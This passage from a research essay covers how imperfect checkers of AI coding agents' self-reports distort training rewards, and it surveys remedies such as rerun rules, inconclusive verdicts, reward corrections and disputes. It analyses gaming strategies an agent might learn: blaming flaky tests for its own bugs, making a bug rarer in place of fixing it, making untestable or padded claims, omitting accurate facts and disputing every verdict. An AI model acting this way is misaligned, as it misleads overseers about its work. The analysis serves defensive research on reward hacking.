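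Some test tasks should contain a known flaky test, and in others the agent's edit should be able to introduce a real race condition. These tasks would show whether agents learn to blame flakiness for their own bugs. The researchers should also count how often agents rerun tests or query services before reporting. If a report leaves out a fact, the researchers can ask the agent about it directly. A correct answer would show that the agent knew the fact or could recover it from its records.

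Each arm needs several runs and regular measurements. Bottman and Oblomkov's two runs at a payoff ratio of 0.93 differed only in their random seeds, yet only one recovered. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85% in the share of facts stated specifically, at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment would need about 700 independent facts per arm. Facts from the same task or training run are not independent, so the real number would be higher.

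If specific claims become rarer in the random arms but not under the unrelated penalty, agents are probably avoiding the checks, not just reacting to noise. If the third arm loses only claims about services, an agent can adapt to one bad check and remain as informative about everything else.

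## Preventing false mismatches and limiting their effect

Until someone runs such an experiment, a training team can't know how many false mismatches would make its agent's reports worse. The safest course is to prevent as many as possible before training and during the check, then limit the damage from the rest through the verdict and the reward. No single measure is enough, and Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested most remedies for checker errors against only one kind of error.

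### Screening tasks before training

In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li and colleagues removed 166 SWE-Gym tasks because their results varied between runs. This screening takes little compute, since at three runs of each reference solution, the 2,438 SWE-Gym candidates need about 7,300 test suite runs and no calls to a language model.

Three runs miss many unstable tasks, however. If a task's suite fails at random in a share $f$ of runs, all $n$ results agree with probability

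$$(1-f)^n + f^n$$

| Share of runs that fail | Chance of passing a 3-run screen | 10-run screen | 30-run screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 74% |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 4% |
| 50% | 25% | 0.2% | Almost zero |

The screen also checks only whether a test's results are consistent, so it keeps a task whose test always rejects a valid alternative fix. Discarding every flaky task leaves the agent with no practice in reporting flaky tests. It may be better to keep a few with known failure rates and check the agent's claims about them against saved logs.

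Li and colleagues also froze what the sandbox receives from the network. Their package mirror keeps the exact files and version information that were available when they admitted a task, so an installation gives the same result months later. For the few tasks whose tests send web requests, they recorded every request and response while running the reference solution. During training, a request gets the recorded response if its method, address and content match those of a recorded request. If no recorded request matches, they exclude the task.

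That last rule matters because a correct solution may send a different request than the reference solution. If the trainer counted the missing response as a test failure, the checker would always reject such a solution, as happened with the package caches that held only the reference solution's packages. Exclusion avoids the false mismatch but loses the task. Recorded responses also become outdated, so the agent may learn to use a version of a web service that no longer exists.

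Some nondeterminism still remained. A few tests depended on the order in which the file system lists files, and Li and colleagues accepted this as noise. They also measured how much imperfect replay affects their training method, which restores a sandbox to an earlier step and tries a different action. When they replaced the output of 5% of replayed steps with one drawn from earlier reruns, the trained model's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 36.2% to 35.6%, and at 10% it fell to 34.8%. Averaging two replays recovered about half a point, though each figure comes from a single training run. Li and colleagues point out that averaging generally can't remove a systematic error.

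### Freezing the state and rerunning the check

The trainer should save the sandbox's state as soon as the agent submits its report, before closing the sandbox. Then later changes can't affect the verdict, and every rerun of the check starts from the same state. A copy of the files is enough for claims about edits. For a claim about a running service, the copy has to include memory and processes, or the trainer has to query the service while the sandbox is still open. Neither method can freeze an outside database or website, so the trainer should record the responses that the agent received from it.

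In Li and colleagues' timings, ordinary training on a batch of 64 attempts took 100 seconds, and creating and restoring up to four snapshots per attempt added 36 seconds. If the added time is proportional to the number of snapshots, one per attempt would add about 9%. Snapshots that include large databases or running programs would probably take longer.

For a claim about a past run, such as "all 212 tests passed", the checker should read the log of that run. The trainer must store this log where the agent can't edit it. A rerun is appropriate for a claim about the current state, such as "the bug is fixed".

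Suppose that claim is true, but the test for the bug fails in 10% of runs for an unrelated reason. A checker that runs the test once has an α of 10%. If it reruns the test after a failure and returns a mismatch only after three failures in a row, α falls to 0.1³, or 0.1%, provided the failures are independent. Checking an accurate claim then takes only 1.11 runs on average, because most pass on the first run.

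The same rule also makes false claims harder to catch. If the agent has not fixed the bug, and the bug appears in half of all runs, three runs in a row will fail only 12.5% of the time. For this comparison, J falls from 0.40 to 0.12.

| Condition for a mismatch | α | δ, bug always appears | δ, bug appears half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure | 10% | 100% | 50% |
| Two failures in a row | 1% | 100% | 25% |
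| Three failures in a row | 0.1% | 100% | 12.5% |
| At least four failures in ten runs | 1.3% | 100% | 83% |

Under the three-failure rule, falsely claiming to have fixed this intermittent bug earns a positive net reward on average unless the penalty λ is more than seven times the reward $b$ for a passing claim. An agent could also reduce its risk of a penalty by making the bug rarer instead of fixing it. If the bug appeared in a fifth of runs, the rule would catch the false claim less than 1% of the time.

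Counting failures over ten runs works much better for intermittent bugs, such as race conditions, but it takes at least seven runs to clear an accurate claim, so a trainer could reserve it for those bugs. Running the same test on the code from before the agent's edit also helps. If the test failed half the time before the edit and still does, the agent probably hasn't fixed the bug.

These figures assume that each run is independent. If half of the 10% failure rate comes from outages that last through all three runs, the three-failure rule lowers α only to about 5%. The reruns should therefore use different machines and be spread over time. These changes can't remove errors in the check itself. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an answer checker's errors had a correlation of 0.53 across eight attempts at the same problem, though the problem's difficulty may explain part of this. Adding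 language-model judges can help less than expected for the same reason. In another study they cite, nine leading judges made such similar mistakes that they were worth only about two independent votes.

Reruns do little to protect an agent that accurately reports a rare failure. If one of the 212 tests failed in the agent's run and the suite passes in 81% of reruns, three reruns will all pass 53% of the time, making the accurate report look false. The checker needs the original log to verify such a report.

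### Allowing an inconclusive verdict

If a checker can only return a match or a mismatch, its verdict is a guess when reruns disagree or the log is missing. It needs a third verdict for claims that the evidence does not settle.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that audits recorded benchmark scores without changing them. For each attempt, the system reruns the benchmark's own grader on the agent's saved output and compares the new result with the agent's claim of success. It marks the claim as false if the rerun reproduces a real failure, or as unconfirmed if it can't reproduce a result offline. Language models label the grader's requirements by importance, using a majority of three votes, but fixed rules produce the verdict.

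The comparison with a new result is meant to separate false claims from grading errors.

Sediqin and colleagues tested the system on five agents and 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. They reran the grader five times on the same output and got identical verdicts on all 108 tasks, although this includes 11 tasks whose graders can't be rerun offline. When they reran the agents, 18% to 46% of tasks changed between a pass, a partial score and a failure. Nearly all the variation they observed therefore came from the agents, not the grader.

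However, the new results often disagreed with the recorded ones on the other 97 tasks.

| Recorded result, all five agents | Attempts | Reversed by the new grading |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 102 | 36 (2 to 9 per agent) |
| Failure | 216 | 8 (1 or 2 per agent) |

Repeatability is not enough, because a grader can give the same verdict five times and still disagree with the original grading, in which case one of the two must be wrong. Sediqin and colleagues trust the new result. But if the saved output lacks a file that the original grader could read, the new grading will fail every time, and the system will mark an accurate claim of success as false. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, they checked every claim the system had marked as false against the record of the agent's work, and all the verdicts held. On Agents' Last Exam, human annotators reviewed samples from two agents. They assessed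 whether the agent had claimed success and how serious a false claim was, but they did not assess whether the new grading was right.

The system failed to settle the result of 10% to 13% of attempts, depending on the agent, including attempts at the 11 tasks it could not grade offline. If a checker used in training were inconclusive this often, the reward assigned to inconclusive verdicts would matter a great deal.

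Suppose a passing claim scores 1, a mismatch scores −9 and an inconclusive verdict scores 0. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.9, an accurate claim scores +0.50 on average and a false one −8.0. If a more cautious checker changes some mismatches to inconclusive verdicts, lowering α to 0.01 and δ to 0.8, the averages become +0.86 and −7.1. Accurate claims then score much higher, and false ones are still heavily penalized.

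In GRPO, however, a reward of 0 acts as a penalty when the other attempts in the group earn more. If seven attempts in a group of eight make a claim that passes and the eighth gets an inconclusive verdict, the eighth has an advantage of −2.65, the same as it would after a mismatch. The trainer can avoid this by giving the inconclusive claim the average reward that the same claim earned in the other attempts.

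#### Claims that nobody can settle

Inconclusive verdicts create an incentive to make claims that the checker can't test. An agent that never tested its date parser under load could write that the fix "should also make the service more reliable during busy periods". No saved record can contradict this claim, so it scores 0, while a false claim that the checker can test scores −8.0 on average. The untestable claim may also impress a reader or a judge that scores the report for helpfulness.

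Penalizing every inconclusive verdict would again punish agents for accurate claims whenever the trainer's system lost a log. The penalty should depend on why the evidence is missing. There should be no penalty for a lost log, but a small one makes sense if the agent could easily have run a test and made the claim without doing so.

Human reviewers can examine a sample of inconclusive claims, but occasional audits are a weak deterrent. If reviewers examine 5% of the claims and always recognize false ones, a penalty of 9 averages only 0.45 per false claim. The penalty would have to be 160 to match the average loss of 8.0 from an ordinary check, and any mistake by a reviewer would then be extremely harmful. Audits are more useful for finding which kinds of claim the checker can't settle, so the trainer can collect better evidence or require the agent to report a specific fact.

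### Correcting the reward for known error rates

Cai and colleagues propose two ways to correct the reward for errors that remain. Both were designed for answers that are right or wrong, with a checker that returns 1 or 0. The backward correction replaces the checker's reward $\tilde{R}$ with

$$\hat{R} = \frac{\tilde{R} - (1-\delta)}{\delta - \alpha}$$

With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.9, an accepted answer gets 1.06 and a rejected one gets −0.12. Correct answers then average 1 and incorrect ones average 0, as they would with a perfect checker.

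The forward correction changes the weight of each answer in the training update. An accepted answer gets a weight of α and a rejected one gets α − 1, or +0.05 and −0.95 in the example. For correct answers, the weights average

$$(1-\alpha)\alpha + \alpha(\alpha-1) = 0$$

For incorrect answers, they average α − δ, or −0.85. So the expected update only pushes the model away from incorrect answers, in the same direction as an update from perfect rewards. This method needs an estimate of α but not of δ, and it does not divide by δ − α, which can be close to zero.

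GRPO's usual normalization cancels both corrections if the trainer applies them first. Cai and colleagues therefore skip this normalization and use the corrected values directly in the update. Some of the improvement they report may come from skipping normalization rather than from the corrections.

#### Estimating α and testing the corrections

To estimate α during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck a random sample of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected. Suppose the rules accept 600 answers and reject 400. The model rechecks 40 of the rejected answers and accepts four. At that rate, about 40 of the 400 rejected answers are correct, so the estimate of α is 40/(600 + 40), or about 6%. This assumes that the small model is right and that every answer the rules accepted is correct.

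They compared this method with the uncorrected rules and with a simpler remedy that changes the reward only for answers the second model accepts on rechecking. The table gives each model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Rules only | Rechecked answers restored | Forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
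| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction beat the simpler remedy in 22 of 24 comparisons on individual benchmarks, and its averages were 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than those of the uncorrected rules. Restoring rechecked answers alone lowered the average for three of the four models, possibly because the small model also accepted wrong answers.

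Cai and colleagues also tested the corrections with deliberately wrong estimates of the error rates. The backward correction worked well when the estimates were too low but poorly when they were too high, because its divisor became too small. When the true α was 20%, the forward correction performed about equally well with any estimate from 10% to 30%.

In a harder test, the checker rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and it accepted 20% of incorrect answers. Training without the corrections lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with them raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. The corrections can therefore work when error rates vary. But even in the worst formats, the checker was still more likely to accept a correct answer (55%) than an incorrect one (20%).

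#### When the correction fails

Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on mathematics problems where half the reference answers were wrong. They gave it the true noise rates, which a trainer would normally have to estimate, but the model did no better than one trained with ordinary GRPO. They tried five modified algorithms in all, including some that discard groups in which every attempt has the same reward. Models trained with these algorithms scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below a model trained with ordinary GRPO on correct reference answers. On the database-query task, models trained with the forward correction on the original examples were 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than models trained on the repaired ones.

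The two sets of results are compatible. When a question's reference answer is wrong, J is negative for that question, but a correction based on average error rates still favors the accepted wrong answer and trains the model toward the mistake. For the same reason, no correction based on an average α will help when an agent correctly reports that a service is healthy but the check fails because the trainer has already closed the sandbox. The trainer has to repair that check.

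### Correcting the penalty for each claim

The backward correction has a version for claims in a report. Let $m$ be 1 if the checker returns a mismatch and 0 if it returns a match. Instead of subtracting $\lambda m$, the trainer subtracts

$$\lambda\,\frac{m-\alpha}{\delta-\alpha}$$

An accurate claim gets a mismatch with probability α, so its average penalty is λ(α − α)/(δ − α), which is zero. An inaccurate claim gets one with probability δ, so its average penalty is λ. With λ = 9, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.9, a match brings a bonus of 0.53 and a mismatch brings a penalty of 10.06. For accurate claims, the bonuses offset the false mismatches on average, so an agent that is certain of a claim no longer loses reward on average by making it. I derived this from the backward correction, and none of the experiments above tests it.

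The result depends on the estimate of α. If the trainer uses an estimate $\hat{\alpha}$ and knows δ, an accurate claim has an average penalty of

$$\lambda\,\frac{\alpha-\hat{\alpha}}{\delta-\hat{\alpha}}$$

Suppose the trainer assumes α is 5% for every claim and uses λ = 9 and δ = 0.9. All the true rates in the table except the 10% come from earlier examples.

| Accurate claim | True α | Average reward |
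|---|---|---|
| The agent edited the parser | 1% | +0.42 |
| Claim with the assumed error rate | 5% | 0 |
| Claim with twice the assumed error rate | 10% | −0.53 |
| All 212 tests passed, checked by a rerun | 19% | −1.48 |
| The service is healthy, checked after the sandbox closes | 100% | −10.06 |

If the estimate is too low, the agent again has a reason to omit accurate claims, while an estimate that is too high rewards it for making claims that are easy to verify. For example, an agent that lists 20 edited files earns an average reward of 8.5, which nearly offsets the penalty for one false claim elsewhere in the report.

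The trainer therefore needs a separate estimate for each type of claim. The trainer can get one by running the check on claims known to be accurate, using saved workspaces. Estimating an α of 5% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,800 independent checks per type. The trainer also has to repeat the measurement during training, because the agent's claims change.

The correction becomes unstable when the checker is uninformative. If α is 0.4 and δ is 0.5, a match adds 4λ to the reward and a mismatch subtracts 6λ, so chance determines most of the reward. Leaving such claims out of the reward would be better.

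GRPO also limits the correction's effect. If eight reports make the same single claim, normalization cancels the correction, and one false mismatch still produces an advantage of −2.65. The correction matters only when reports make different claims. It removes the average penalty for making a true claim, but it does not make the verdicts less noisy.

### Smaller penalties, payments and dropped samples

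Simpler changes to the reward don't require the trainer to know the error rates. The table compares them with the corrected penalty, using α = 0.05 and δ = 0.9. Leaving a claim out earns 0 in every row.

| Reward rule | Accurate claim | Inaccurate claim |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 9 | −0.45 | −8.1 |
| Penalty of 3 | −0.15 | −2.7 |
| Penalty of 9, payment of 1 for a match | +0.50 | −8.0 |
| Corrected penalty of 9 | 0 | −9.0 |
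| Corrected penalty of 9, payment of 1 for a match | +0.95 | −8.9 |
| Mismatches left out of training, no payment | 0 | 0 |

A smaller penalty reduces the loss from each false mismatch, but unless accurate claims are rewarded, an agent still scores higher by staying silent than by making an accurate claim. A smaller penalty also deters false claims less, and GRPO's normalization may cancel the reduction entirely.

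Rewarding specific claims directly discourages silence by raising the α at which a true claim stops being worthwhile. The trainer should choose in advance which facts earn this bonus, such as test results and known problems, because rewarding every claim encourages filler. Combining the bonus with the corrected penalty gives the best average rewards in the table, but only if the estimated error rates are right.

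In the programming experiment described earlier, leaving doubtful samples out of training preserved more learning than a penalty did, but cheating spread in more runs. Leaving out whole reports can also bias the model toward brevity. With an α of 5% and independent errors, a trainer who drops every report with a mismatch will lose 19% of accurate reports with four claims and 64% of those with 20, so the model learns mostly from short reports. Dropping only the doubtful claim's contribution to the reward avoids most of this bias. A sensible rule would do this when reruns disagree and keep the penalty when the evidence against the claim is clear.

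### Letting the agent dispute a check

The agent often has information that the checker lacks, such as that the service was healthy at second 6 or that a package installation changed the lock file. A trainer could show the agent the evidence behind a mismatch and allow it one reply, in which it must point to a log entry, a file or a test that contradicts the verdict. A second, more thorough checker would then examine the cited item in the saved workspace.

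Suppose the agent disputes every mismatch, and the reviewer upholds 90% of disputes about accurate claims and 5% of those about false claims. α then falls from 5% to 0.5%, and δ falls from 90% to 85.5%. J stays at 0.85, but the highest penalty at which an agent certain of a true claim does no worse by reporting it than by staying silent rises from 19 to 199 times the payment for a passing claim.

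Letting the agent dispute mismatches could create many reviews. If 95% of 10,000 claims are accurate, a checker with α = 0.05 and δ = 0.9 returns 925 mismatches, and the agent might dispute all of them. An automatic reviewer would have to handle most of them by reading saved records and rerunning tests on another machine, while people examined a sample.

The agent also needs a reason not to dispute correct verdicts. If a successful dispute removes the penalty λ and an unsuccessful one costs an extra $k$, a dispute is worthwhile when its chance of success exceeds

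$$\frac{k}{k+\lambda}$$

With λ = 9 and $k = 1$, the agent should dispute every mismatch if the reviewer wrongly upholds more than 10% of false disputes. Raising $k$ to 9 moves this threshold to 50%, but an agent with an accurate claim and only a 40% chance of proving it will then accept the false mismatch.

To choose $k$, the trainer has to know how often the reviewer is wrong. The trainer can measure this by including test cases. In some, the agent's claim is known to be false and the mismatch is correct, so any dispute is unjustified. Others use a deliberately faulty check that an accurate agent should dispute. Together, these cases measure both kinds of reviewer error and show whether the agent has started to dispute everything. They work only if the agent can't recognize them.

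To keep agents from blaming every failure on a flaky test, the reviewer should rerun the test on the code from before and after the agent's edit, regardless of how convincing the agent's explanation sounds. If the test fails only on the edited code, a single passing rerun should not be enough to decide in the agent's favor.

None of the training experiments described here let an agent dispute a verdict. Cai and colleagues came closest by rechecking rejected answers, but the trainer chose which answers to recheck at random and the model gave no reasons. Their results also show that rechecking can do harm, since restoring the answers that a weak second checker accepted lowered the average score in three of four models.

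Disputes could be useful even if the reviewer upholds only a few of them. If agents repeatedly dispute mismatches about running services, citing a healthy response from just before the sandbox closed, the trainer can find the faulty check and fix it for every later attempt.
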